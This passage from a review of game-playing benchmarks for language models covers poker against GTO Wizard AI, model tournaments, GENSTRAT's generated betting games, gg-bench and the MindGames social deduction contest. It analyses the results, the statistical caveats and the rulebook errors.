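| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
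| No language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

In the last row, the software always took the first action on its own list and did as well as GPT-5.5 did unaided. GPT-5.5 did better when it chose from the list, so its choices evidently improved on always taking the first action. The improvement for Opus 4.7 is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

Li and colleagues suggest that models already know the relevant poker theory but often apply the wrong idea to a given hand. Their results are consistent with this, but the software also prevents the models from misreading cards and supplies tables of how often to raise, call or fold with each starting hand. The models may have lacked some of that knowledge, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the three kinds of help.

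GTO Wizard, where Provost and colleagues work, has a commercial interest in these results. It sells subscriptions to a poker training tool (Pitt 2026, *More Powerful Than Ever*), and a benchmark that no chatbot can beat is good publicity for that tool. The program is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how close its strategy is to equilibrium. Li and colleagues, who work at two Chinese universities, found losses of a similar size, which gives the results some support, but they too relied on GTO Wizard's server and its luck adjustment.

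### Expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player never takes and that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is playing an action from the equilibrium mix too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, only frequency mistakes are possible, because every move earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often.

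Both kinds occur in poker. In a simplified final round with 100 chips in the pot, Ann has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. She can bet 100 chips or check, which ends the betting. If she bets, Ben can call or fold. In equilibrium, Ann always bets her unbeatable hands and bluffs with half of the worthless ones, and Ben calls half the time. A bluff wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half, so it earns 0 on average, the same as checking with a worthless hand.

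The table shows Ann's average winnings when Ben sticks to the equilibrium and when he has noticed her habits and responds as well as he can.

| Ann's strategy | Ben sticks to equilibrium | Ben adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 75 | 75 |
| Never bluffs | 75 | 50 |
| Bluffs with every worthless hand | 75 | 50 |
| Never bets at all | 50 | 50 |

Never bluffing is a frequency mistake. It costs Ann nothing until Ben realises that he should fold whenever she bets. Always bluffing is also a frequency mistake, which Ben can exploit by always calling. Failing to bet an unbeatable hand is an expected-value mistake, and it costs Ann money even if Ben never notices.

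GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so the benchmark detects only mistakes that lose expected value against it. A model could break even and still be easy to exploit. A model's loss is only a minimum estimate of its exploitability, since an opponent who played the best response to GPT-5.3 would win at least as much from the model as GTO Wizard AI does.

Provost and colleagues think the models are highly exploitable. When GPT-5.3 faces a raise before any shared cards appear, it raises again only with its best hands and calls with almost everything else. An observant opponent would know to fold most hands when GPT-5.3 raises again. The models also randomize their choices with each starting hand much less than the program does.

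This is good evidence of predictable play in the benchmark, but the models had instructions to maximise their winnings against a program that approximates equilibrium. Randomising earns nothing extra against such an opponent, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly might still play predictably. Foster's results with matrix games make it likely that many models would be predictable anyway. Testing this would require GTO Wizard to include an opponent that adapts, which Provost and colleagues name as future work.

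### Tournaments between models

The benchmark gives a model no reason to study its opponent, but tournaments between models do, because a model that notices a rival folding too often can win chips from it. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle added poker to their Game Arena, along with the social deduction game Werewolf. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes the poker event as a knockout between the top eight models at two-player no-limit hold'em, where they must infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their styles.

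Another contest allows a direct comparison with the solver-based ranking. Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, seated seven models at one table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. The models could keep notes between hands, and the blinds rose during each tournament. Four of the seven had also played GTO Wizard AI:

| | Against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) | Poker Arena (total chips) |
|---|---|---|
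| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | −1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | +15,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | −2,095 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +3,705 |

Grok 4 was by far the worst of the four against the program but came second in the tournaments, and the correlation between the two rankings is exactly zero. One possible reason is that Grok bet or raised more than three times for every call, the highest rate in the field. Such aggression would work well against opponents who fold too easily but badly against a program that calls as often as it should.

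But luck could also explain most of the disagreement. *Poker Arena* has only 1,000 hands and no correction for luck like AIVAT. Only Claude's profit had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, so Grok's second place could easily have been luck. The games also differ, since equilibrium play no longer guarantees a player against losses with seven players.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) is larger, with 17 models and 20,000 hands at tables of ten. It replayed the same shuffled decks with the models in different seats to even out the luck. GPT-5.2 came first, which fits the good results of OpenAI's next models against GTO Wizard AI. The rest of the ranking looks erratic, with GPT-5.1 seven places below the older GPT-5. In the trial games, a model's final chip count varied widely between sets of shuffles even when every model kept the same seat.

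Singla and colleagues also score each model on nine skills, and argue that this profile is more informative than ranking the models by chips won. Grok had the highest average score, while Claude, which won the most chips, came fifth of seven. Some of the scores are based on very little play. Grok's top score for bluffing comes from six bluffs, but Singla and colleagues treat the measure as reliable only from 20.

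### Whether a written read of an opponent affects play

One of the nine skills is opponent reading. Half of its score comes from a panel of three LLMs, which reads a model's explanations and gives full marks if they name an opponent, describe a tendency and state an adjustment. The panel sees the action but not the opponent's record, so it can score an invented tendency as highly as a real one.

The other half measures how much a model's actions vary with which opponents are still in the hand. This is closer to functional theory of mind, but a model can score well without forming any view of its opponents. For example, if one opponent bets often and another rarely does, a player who looks only at the current bet will fold more often when the first is still in the hand.

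Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, studied models' reasoning and play together and found that models rely on rules of thumb, get facts about the game wrong, and sometimes act against their own reasoning (a "knowing–doing" gap). The team first tried to fix these problems by training a model on examples and then rewarding individual steps. This improved the style of the model's reasoning, but it still did not play the equilibrium accurately.

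Their next system, ToolPoker, teaches a model to call outside poker solvers. The solvers supply an equilibrium action, the likely hands of each player and the hand's equity, which is the share of the pot it would win on average. ToolPoker plays much better and gives more accurate explanations. These explanations are useful to someone learning poker. But because the solver has already supplied the action, a good explanation is not evidence that the model could have found it by reasoning.

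In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) make the strongest claim for written opponent models. They had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 20 sessions of 100 hands each, and let the agents keep notes in a file in half of the sessions. They graded the notes from level 0 (nothing about any particular opponent) to level 5 (a view of what the opponent thinks of the agent). Agents with a file typically progressed from labels such as "aggressive player" to predictions, and sometimes reached level 5. Agents without a file stayed at level 0 in every session. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind.

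The perfect split follows from the method, because Lin and Hou graded the files and had forbidden the other agents to create any. An agent without a file would have scored 0 even if it had a detailed view of its opponents. Lin and Hou acknowledge that the instructions differed between the groups. They also say that nobody prompted the agents to model each other, but the agents that received no strategy advice were told to track their opponents.

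The evidence from the agents' actual play is weaker:

- After an agent first labelled an opponent, its behaviour changed about twice as much as that of agents without notes at an arbitrary point in the session. A significance test didn't rule out chance (p = 0.26).
- The labels pointed in the right direction 55% of the time, which is little better than a coin flip. There may not have been much to find, since all three players were the same model. The more emphatic labels did tend to describe players whose behaviour was further from average.
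- Agents with notes followed a standard chart of starting hands less closely, 67% of the time compared with 79%. Lin and Hou interpret this as a departure from optimal play in order to exploit opponents. But the chart is for larger tables, and they admit that good players enter many more hands when there are only three at the table. Departing from it could bring an agent closer to equilibrium.
- The average gap between the richest and poorest player was larger with notes, at 45,246 chips, but the difference could be chance. The figure is also odd, because three players who start with 10,000 chips each have only 30,000 between them unless they can buy more.

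In some cases, agents seem to act on their notes about an opponent. One agent wrote that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the stage when the fourth shared card appears. It then raised three times with a weak hand, a nine and a six, until Doyle folded. The agent might have made the same bluff without the note, since agents without notes also bluffed in 14% to 20% of hands.

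Singla and colleagues came closer to testing whether notes affect play. They dealt the same cards to models that had notes from an earlier tournament and to models that started with none. With the notes, GPT-5.4 earned 115 chips more per session, Kimi K2 earned 109 fewer and Claude 43 fewer. Each condition had only ten sessions, and none of these differences is statistically significant. Even a clear effect wouldn't show that the models had used what they wrote about their opponents, because the notes could also contain general advice on how to play. A better test would be to change one line of the notes to say that Doyle rarely folds, and see whether the model stops bluffing him.

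## Freshly generated betting games: GENSTRAT

People have written so much about Texas hold'em that a model may have read good advice for many of the hands it plays. Vartan Shadarevian and colleagues built *GENSTRAT*, a program that invents new card games, so that models would have to work from the rules alone. Many of the games are also small enough to solve exactly, so researchers can compare models' play with the true equilibrium rather than an approximation.

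### How the generator builds a game

Every game is a two-player zero-sum betting game with imperfect information. The generator first randomly picks a series of phases, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at hidden cards. It then picks the details, including the deck, the hand size, the betting order and the rule for comparing hands at the end. Some phases happen only if a condition is met, such as a player holding a pair. Each building block has its own rule text, so the generator can assemble a rulebook along with the game. It can recreate any game from the stored settings and a number called the seed.

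Random combinations often make bad games. The program therefore plays each one 2,000 times with random moves, and rejects it in any of these cases:

- The players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions are almost always true or almost always false.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
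- The rules contain a branch that can never be reached.

About one in six games passed (2,000 of 12,351). Shadarevian and colleagues then picked 50 for the benchmark by repeatedly adding the game that differed most from those already chosen. This gives a wide range of games but favours unusual ones, so the 50 are not a typical sample of the generator's output.

### One game from the deal to the showdown

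Seed 4643 produces one of the eight hardest games in the benchmark. The deck has eight cards: the 10, Jack, Queen and King of clubs and of hearts. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and get three private cards. Some hands also let a player see one of the opponent's cards. For example, Bob sees one of Alice's cards if he holds at least two clubs.

In the first betting round, the players can stake as many chips as they like. If Alice bets and Bob folds, she wins the 3 chips he put in. If nobody folds and both players still have more than 3 chips, the game goes on:

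1. Each player may look at a random card in the other's hand, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it.
2. Each player draws a card.
3. Whoever has more chips gets a free look at one of the other's cards.
4. The players bet again, this time with a fixed stake of one chip.

A player who reads ahead will see that neither look helps. The draw empties the deck, so each player then holds four of the eight cards and can work out the other's four by elimination. Nobody bets between the paid look and the draw, so a player has no reason to risk a chip on the look.

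After the betting, if either player has a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff. Bob can win a chip by choosing Press, whatever Alice does. If Alice has a King, each player may also swap a random card with the other.

At the showdown, the hand with more points wins. Jacks, Queens and Kings count 11, 12 and 13, but each King carries a 3-point penalty, so it is worth the same as a 10. A pair of Jacks adds 3 points. If Alice ends up with a 10, both Jacks and a Queen, she has 10 + 11 + 11 + 12 + 3 = 47 points. Bob must have the other 10, the other Queen and both Kings, which make 10 + 12 + 10 + 10 = 42, so Alice wins.

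### Five measures of complexity

Shadarevian and colleagues rate the complexity of each game on five scales, using simulated players instead of language models:

- State space is the number of different situations that come up in 3,000 deals of random play.
- Temporal contingency is high when the better of two actions depends on later play and on cards the player can't see. It is low when one action is better whatever happens.
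- Opponent dependence is how much the comparison between actions changes from one opponent to another.
- Information is how much a simple search program loses if it ignores its own cards when planning.
- Precision is the cost of narrowly missing the best action, for example by betting 3 chips when 4 would be best.

The "temporal contingency" measure captures uncertainty as well as the planning its name suggests. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a game in which a player makes one guess about a hidden coin toss would get the highest possible score, even though it requires no planning. A model that does well on games with high temporal contingency may therefore be good at planning, at reasoning about hidden cards, or at both.

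### The tournament

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. The twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. Every pair played each deal twice, swapping seats, so an advantage like Bob's in game 4643 cancels out.

The ratings are based on margins, meaning one player's gain minus the other's. Winning 3 chips gives a margin of 6, because the opponent has lost 3. As in the Bradley–Terry model, each model i has a strength αᵢ, but the difference between two strengths predicts a margin instead of the odds of winning:

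expected margin of i over j = αᵢ − αⱼ

The strengths add up to zero. A model rated 1 above another should win half a chip per deal from it on average.

| | All 50 games (95% interval) | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.28 |
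| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −4.05 |

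GPT-6 Astra's interval overlaps with those of all five models below it, so its first place is uncertain. It met only four opponents and was nearly level with two of its closest rivals, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its lead seems to come largely from 100 pairs of deals against Claude Fable 5.1, in which its average margin was 0.84. The ranking also depends on counting chips rather than wins. A rating based on wins alone favours models that often win small amounts, and the resulting order has a correlation of only 0.77 with the order in the table.

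On the eight hardest games, the gap between the top and bottom models grows from 3.3 chips to 5.6, or 1.7 times as much. Llama is not solely responsible. Without it, the gap grows from 1.3 chips to 2.7. But two other things make the increase look larger than it is:

- Shadarevian and colleagues combined the five measures into a single difficulty score, with weights that depend on how the models' results varied. Such a score will tend to pick games that separate the models. This matters little, because the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, a measure that doesn't use the models' results, have a gap of 5.2 chips.
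- The hardest games tend to have higher stakes. When payoffs are scaled by how much they vary in random play, the gap is only 1.35 times as large as on all 50 games.

The weakest models lose mostly through basic mistakes. Weak hands account for 56% of their deficit against the top six, and the single error that loses them the most chips is calling a bet with a weak hand. The top models rarely make this error, and differ from each other mainly on games with high temporal contingency. More thinking time probably helps. In a separate test, all four model families won more chips with a higher thinking setting, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and that result came from three games.

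### Exact equilibrium play as the opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues computed an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against it in both seats, in 1,080 matches. The five frontier models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28, although no player can beat an equilibrium strategy on average over both seats. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal.

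This is a clear advance on earlier models. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies beat every language model it faced, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, at two simplified forms of poker.

A second test used the models' decisions from the tournament. For 24 of the solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated each decision's regret, meaning how many fewer chips it would win than the best action if both sides played the rest of the deal at equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. For the frontier models as a group, this share fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third, while for the weakest models it fell from 89% to 69%.

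The figures for the hardest third come from only two games, because most of the others were too large to solve on one machine. A sample of play from one of these larger games contained millions of different situations. The evidence for near-perfect play therefore comes mostly from the easier games, and the games where the models differ most have no known solution to compare the models' play with.

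#### Why models can break even without randomising

GPT-6 Astra rarely randomizes its choices. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where equilibrium play requires a mix of actions. Astra changed its answer in only 9% of those situations.

This is compatible with its results, because a player who always chooses the same action from an equilibrium mix gets only the frequencies wrong, and this error causes no regret against an equilibrium opponent.

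One of the smaller games, seed 4968, has a deck of three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. A public rule reveals who holds the Queen, and the player holding it knows that a bet must come from the Jack or the King. In equilibrium, the other player always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack 9 times out of 13. About 41% of bets are then bluffs (9 out of 22), and the player with the Queen does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-5.4 and Astra both derived this equilibrium in their written reasoning.

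The models in the tournament almost never bluffed in this game. GPT-5.4 folded the Queen, which turned out to be right. Astra did bluff, but Llama called every time, so Astra lost six chips per bluff. Astra came first overall, but its rating on this game is −0.95. Its bluffs had no regret by the equilibrium standard, but they were bad moves against Llama. Astra could not have taken this into account, because opponents were anonymous.

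The finding about randomising needs qualification. GPT-5.4's answers to the repeated prompts were statistically indistinguishable from the equilibrium mix, although its tournament choices did differ from that mix. Three Google models ran with a fixed random seed, so each model's ten answers would have been identical whatever probabilities it assigned to the actions.

Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent who knew how a model plays in these situations could win only about 0.02 chips a deal from Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. One reason is that the strongest models usually settle on the action that is more common at equilibrium, while weaker models more often settle on the rarer one. But the researchers assume equilibrium play everywhere else, so their estimates leave out what an opponent could win from a model's other mistakes.

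A model could break even and still be easy to exploit. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that two leading poker programs, Act1 and Slumbot, were within 2 big blinds per hundred hands of each other in head-to-head play, but a method for finding weaknesses showed Slumbot to be more exploitable by 130 big blinds per hundred hands. According to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), the programs that finished second and third in that year's competition were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

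### Known and hidden opponents

Another experiment tested whether models could take advantage of an opponent's strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B wrote programs that played 20 of the games. Five models played against these programs with a full description of the program's strategy added to the rulebook, and three of the five also played without the description. The descriptions were evidently clear, since independent readers used those of Claude's programs to predict 755 moves and got all of them right.

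The description improved results by an average of 0.72 chips a game. Shadarevian and colleagues also scored each model in five games that they could solve exactly, from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best.

| | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | not tested |
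| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 are due to luck in the deals. The sample is small, and the interval for GPT-5.4's first score runs from 0.82 to 1.28. Still, four of the five models seem to have responded almost perfectly once they knew the strategy. Llama did no better with the description than without it. Riemer and colleagues similarly found that an older Llama chose badly at rock-paper-scissors even when told the opponent's next move.

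A language model that sees only one deal has almost no information about its opponent's strategy, so even a perfect reasoner would usually score below 1 when that strategy is hidden. The lower scores against hidden strategies are therefore not evidence of poor opponent modelling. It would help to know how the equilibrium strategy scores against the same programs, because that would show how much of the gap a player could close without knowing anything about the opponent.

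Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves from 0 to 3 for its attention to the opponent, to the player's own cards and to future turns. In games where private cards mattered most, each extra point for reasoning about them was associated with 1.15 more chips than in other games. The corresponding figure for planning was 0.93 chips in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no such link with winnings, even in games with high opponent dependence. The pattern was the same with four different judges.

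These are only correlations. A model may write more about its cards in deals where the cards decide the result. When Shadarevian and colleagues used an earlier set of complexity measures, neither of the two positive results was statistically significant, so the results depend on the definition of complexity.

The games also offer little to gain from thinking about the opponent, which makes the lack of a benefit less surprising. With the simulated players, choosing the best action against a known opponent was hardly better in any game than choosing the best one against the whole group. Those players mostly follow random strategies, which probably have fewer habits to exploit than the programs in the experiment did. Strong play in GENSTRAT is therefore weak evidence of functional theory of mind, which requires a player to adapt to an opponent. Testing that would require repeated deals against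 the same opponent and a memory of earlier deals.

### From card games to strategic ability

Shadarevian and colleagues argue that their ranking reflects general strategic skill, and they tested it on three sets of new games:

- They drew ten more games from the generator and predicted each model's strength before play began. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96.
- On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.
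- They also built six quite different games: three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a repeated market competition and a contract negotiation. The correlations for single games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and the pooled ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the original.

The prediction made in advance is especially convincing because it rules out choosing the new games or the analysis to fit. Familiarity with poker doesn't seem to explain the results either, because the leading models' advantage is no greater on games that resemble simple poker.

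Still, high correlations are easy to get when the models differ so much in ability. In both the original and pooled rankings, Llama came last and the five frontier models took the first five places. Among those five, GPT-5.4 dropped from second to fourth. Individual models can also do much better in one game than another. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten in the board game but eighth in the card game Hidden Agenda. A single rating is therefore a poor guide to how well a strong model will do in a particular new game.

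To check whether the ranking simply reflects the models' general capability, Shadarevian and colleagues compared it with LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. LMArena's ranking correlated at 0.72 with the results on the six new games. When they held the LMArena score fixed, the original GENSTRAT ranking still correlated at 0.90 with those results, although with only ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

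So GENSTRAT measures something relevant to games that LMArena doesn't. That could be general reasoning, since LMArena ranks models by which answers people prefer, and they may prefer an answer for its tone or helpfulness. A mathematics or programming leaderboard would be a better control. If GENSTRAT still predicted the new results after allowing for skill in those subjects, that would be much stronger evidence that it measures a specifically strategic ability.

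The ranking may partly reflect how well models read the rules. The rulebooks run from about 8,600 characters to almost 39,000, and they tend to be longer for games with more possible situations. Llama did worse on these games, but more than half of this effect disappeared when Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for rulebook length.

The negotiation is one of two new games that are not zero-sum. Higher-ranked models tended to claim more value for themselves in it (a correlation of 0.82). Ranking was less closely correlated with the total value the two sides created (0.54), so skill at winning chips may be a poorer guide to how well a model finds agreements that benefit both sides. GENSTRAT has no games with more than two players, so it doesn't test alliances or group decisions.

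### Errors in the rulebooks

A later audit found problems in 34 of the 50 rulebooks. Most left out a detail, such as whether a player who wins an auction for a card swap gets to choose the card. Twelve gave the wrong time for deducting a hidden cost. The audit found no fault in the game software, but further checks found one that affected about 1% of the matches.

Every model played both seats, so neither side had clearer or more accurate rules. The errors could still have affected the results, since some models may be better than others at guessing what an unclear rule means. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore replayed four of the affected games in full with corrected text and software, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. They also repeated 542 matches across all 34 games. Of seven pairings, only GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra changed significantly, which is another reason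 not to read much into the order at the top.

For future games, GENSTRAT has a second language model rebuild each game from its rulebook and compare its version with the original. This method caught 66 of 68 harmful faults introduced deliberately as a test. It also produced many false alarms on the real games, so a person still has to check what it finds.

### Games written by a language model

GENSTRAT's games are all made from the same set of building blocks. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a freer approach, gg-bench, in which OpenAI's o1 invented 1,000 two-player games and wrote their code. Some involve claiming numbers, moving pieces along a track or fighting with spells.

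The opponent in each game is a program that learned by playing against itself. Verma and colleagues kept a game only if one version of this program could beat another more than 80% of the time. They used the losing version as the opponent, which guarantees that the opponent can be beaten. After this and other checks, 126 games remained.

Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won between 7% and 10% of their matches. Reasoning models won between 31% and 36%. The best was o1, which may have had an advantage because it wrote the games. The stronger version of the program won 91% of its matches against the same opponents, so much better play was possible. All the models tested are from 2024 or early 2025.

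A win rate in gg-bench is harder to interpret than a result against equilibrium, because nobody knows how good the opponent is in each game. The checks also reduced fighting games from 31% to 9% of the total, probably because their rules are harder to program correctly. Verma and colleagues played ten of the remaining games themselves and found that the code matched the rules in all of them. GENSTRAT's audit was much more thorough, so its longer list of errors doesn't mean its rulebooks are worse.

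### How long new games stay unfamiliar

Generating a new game prevents a model from recalling its solution, but the model can still learn patterns in the generator's output. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. For some question types, comparing the first two probabilities in the text almost always gave the answer. A simple statistical classifier that learned such patterns answered 87% of the questions correctly, about as many as current language models. When Clarke and colleagues removed the description of what causes what, five frontier models' accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

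They recommend keeping a generator secret or, if that is impractical, comparing language models with a simpler model trained on its output. A small card-playing program trained on GENSTRAT's games would be a useful baseline, showing how far a player can get with habits such as folding weak hands, without understanding a new rulebook. The results on the six new games suggest that GENSTRAT's ranking doesn't depend on quirks of the betting games, but the new games run on the same software and have rulebooks written in a similar style.

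Developers can now also train models on generated games. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to design two-player zero-sum games, including betting games with hidden information, and expanded them into 336 variants. It then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a larger model's play in these games. The small model's average score on 13 tests of mathematics, logic and other subjects rose from 45.5 to 62.5, so the training improved more than its play in those games.

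A model with this training would not have seen the exact games that GENSTRAT draws, but it would have practised on similar ones. A higher score could come from better strategic reasoning or from knowing how such games usually work. A tester could compare the model's improvement on GENSTRAT with its improvement on games from an unrelated generator. If only the GENSTRAT score rose, the model would probably have learned the style of GENSTRAT's games.

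## Communication and social deduction: MindGames, Werewolf and Blood on the Clocktower

Players in GENSTRAT's card games face one opponent at a time and can't talk to them. In social deduction games, also called hidden-role games, a group talks freely while some of its members are secretly on the other side. Werewolf and Mafia are party games of this kind. In Werewolf, a small team of werewolves knows everybody's role, while the villagers know only their own. Each night the werewolves choose a villager to kill, and each day the survivors discuss what has happened and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they eliminate all the werewolves.

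Social deduction games look like a natural test of theory of mind. A werewolf who invents a story has to consider what the other players already know and what they might learn the next day, and a villager who hears it has to judge whether an honest player would have said the same thing.

### Why there is no equilibrium to score against

A player in Werewolf can say anything, so the number of possible moves is practically unlimited. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that Nash equilibrium is also a poor standard for team games, because it only requires that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If all the villagers vote for the same innocent person, no single villager can change the result. The vote may therefore be part of an equilibrium, even though the villagers would do far better if they all switched their votes to a werewolf.

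Carminati and colleagues propose a different solution: the best joint plan for the uninformed team against opponents who know the plan and respond as well as they can. They computed it for five- and six-player Avalon, a related game, using game-specific shortcuts that cut the number of positions from about 10⁵⁶ to 10⁸ or fewer. Their fast method works only if players can send private messages and the hidden team is a minority that acts as a single player. If all messages are public, the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

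Even a solved game might be a poor test of language models, because the best way to communicate in it may not resemble conversation. In one of the paper's examples, three players each get a card, two marked Good and one Bad. They talk, then elect one player, and the good team wins if that player is good. The bad player can say whatever a good player would say, so the good team can do no better than elect someone at random, which wins two-thirds of the time.

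The good cards are now marked Good 1 and Good 2, and the good players announce their cards truthfully. If the bad player claims to have Good 1, two players have claimed that card, so the only player who claimed Good 2 must be good. If the bad player claims Good 2, the same reasoning identifies the holder of Good 1. The good team therefore always wins without any insight into the liar.

*The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) describes a similar trick for the television game The Traitors. The loyal players have no real information, so they might as well vote at random. But then the traitors can coordinate their votes without anyone noticing. If everyone agrees to vote for the person on their left, each player gets one vote, and a traitor who votes for anyone else stands out. A benchmark that rewarded this kind of play would not test theory of mind, so most benchmarks score models by their results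 against each other.

### MindGames and its four games

The largest such contest so far is MindGames, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The organisers report in *MINDGAMES* that 76 teams entered 944 agents, most of them language models with some software around them, and that these played 29,571 games. Each of the four games makes a different demand:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players divide 20 units among three fields in each of nine rounds. They can't talk, so they have to work out the opponent's habits from earlier rounds.
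- In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each of five rounds starts with a chat. Each player then decides separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and so has to judge whose promises to believe. Only the highest total score wins.
- In Codenames, two teams of two compete to find their own words on a board of 25. One teammate knows which words they are and gives a one-word clue, so they have to predict what the other will associate with it.
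- In Secret Mafia, two mafiosi play against two villagers, a doctor and a detective. The mafiosi have to keep up a deception over several days, and the others have to see through it.

The first three games formed one track and Secret Mafia another. Each track had a division for open models with up to 9 billion parameters and one without limits. Teams could improve their agents on an open ladder for three months. The organisers then reset all the ratings for a final stage of 4,264 games.

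The ratings come from TrueSkill, which describes each agent's skill with an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. An agent starts at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. A surprising result moves μ more than an expected one, and σ normally shrinks as results accumulate. Unlike the basic Elo system, TrueSkill can handle teams and games with more than two players. It usually treats a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills, so a good detective with weak teammates loses points along with them. Correcting this takes many games with different teammates.

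### A small model ahead of GPT-5

The team In2AI won the unlimited division of the three-game track with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that it had trained by reinforcement learning. Second place went to GPT-5 with prompts written for each game. The overall scores are averages of the ratings for the three games:

| | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
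| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 44.5 ± 2.2 | 39.5 ± 1.6 | 29.9 ± 1.5 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 with prompts | 46.0 ± 0.9 | 34.9 ± 1.0 | 30.4 ± 1.4 | 37.1 |

GPT-5 was slightly ahead in two of the three games, and the small model's higher average comes entirely from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference in the averages is also smaller than its uncertainty, and In2AI had entered many versions of its model. The two systems are better described as level, which is still remarkable given the difference in size.

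In2AI first trained the small model against an open model prompted to be aggressive, cooperative, unpredictable or analytical, then added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other frontier models as opponents. The small model may therefore have learned before the contest how such models tend to play, and had little need to work it out during a game. Another team's trained agents had this problem, learning to counter particular Blotto allocations instead of adapting to each opponent.

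### Winning by outlasting other players' errors

The organisers then audited their own rankings by counting the games in which somebody made an invalid move.

| | Final-stage games | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% |

In Codenames, the errors were illegal clues, which lose the game at once. In Secret Mafia, most errors were invalid moves, and in 45 cases an agent tried to protect a player who was already out of the game.

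The top agent in the small-model division of Secret Mafia erred in 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent erred in 129. The runner-up erred in 10 of its 132 games, and an opponent erred in 131. An agent could evidently climb this ranking by making valid moves when its opponents did not. Games cut short by an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, which left little time for deduction.

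The figure of 129 probably overstates the effect. Most errors in Secret Mafia didn't end anyone's game, because the software silently corrected invalid moves by the doctor or the detective. Opponents' errors led to a forfeit in 61 of the 130 games. The published data also label every other player an "opponent", so teammates may have made some of those errors and hurt the top agent's chances.

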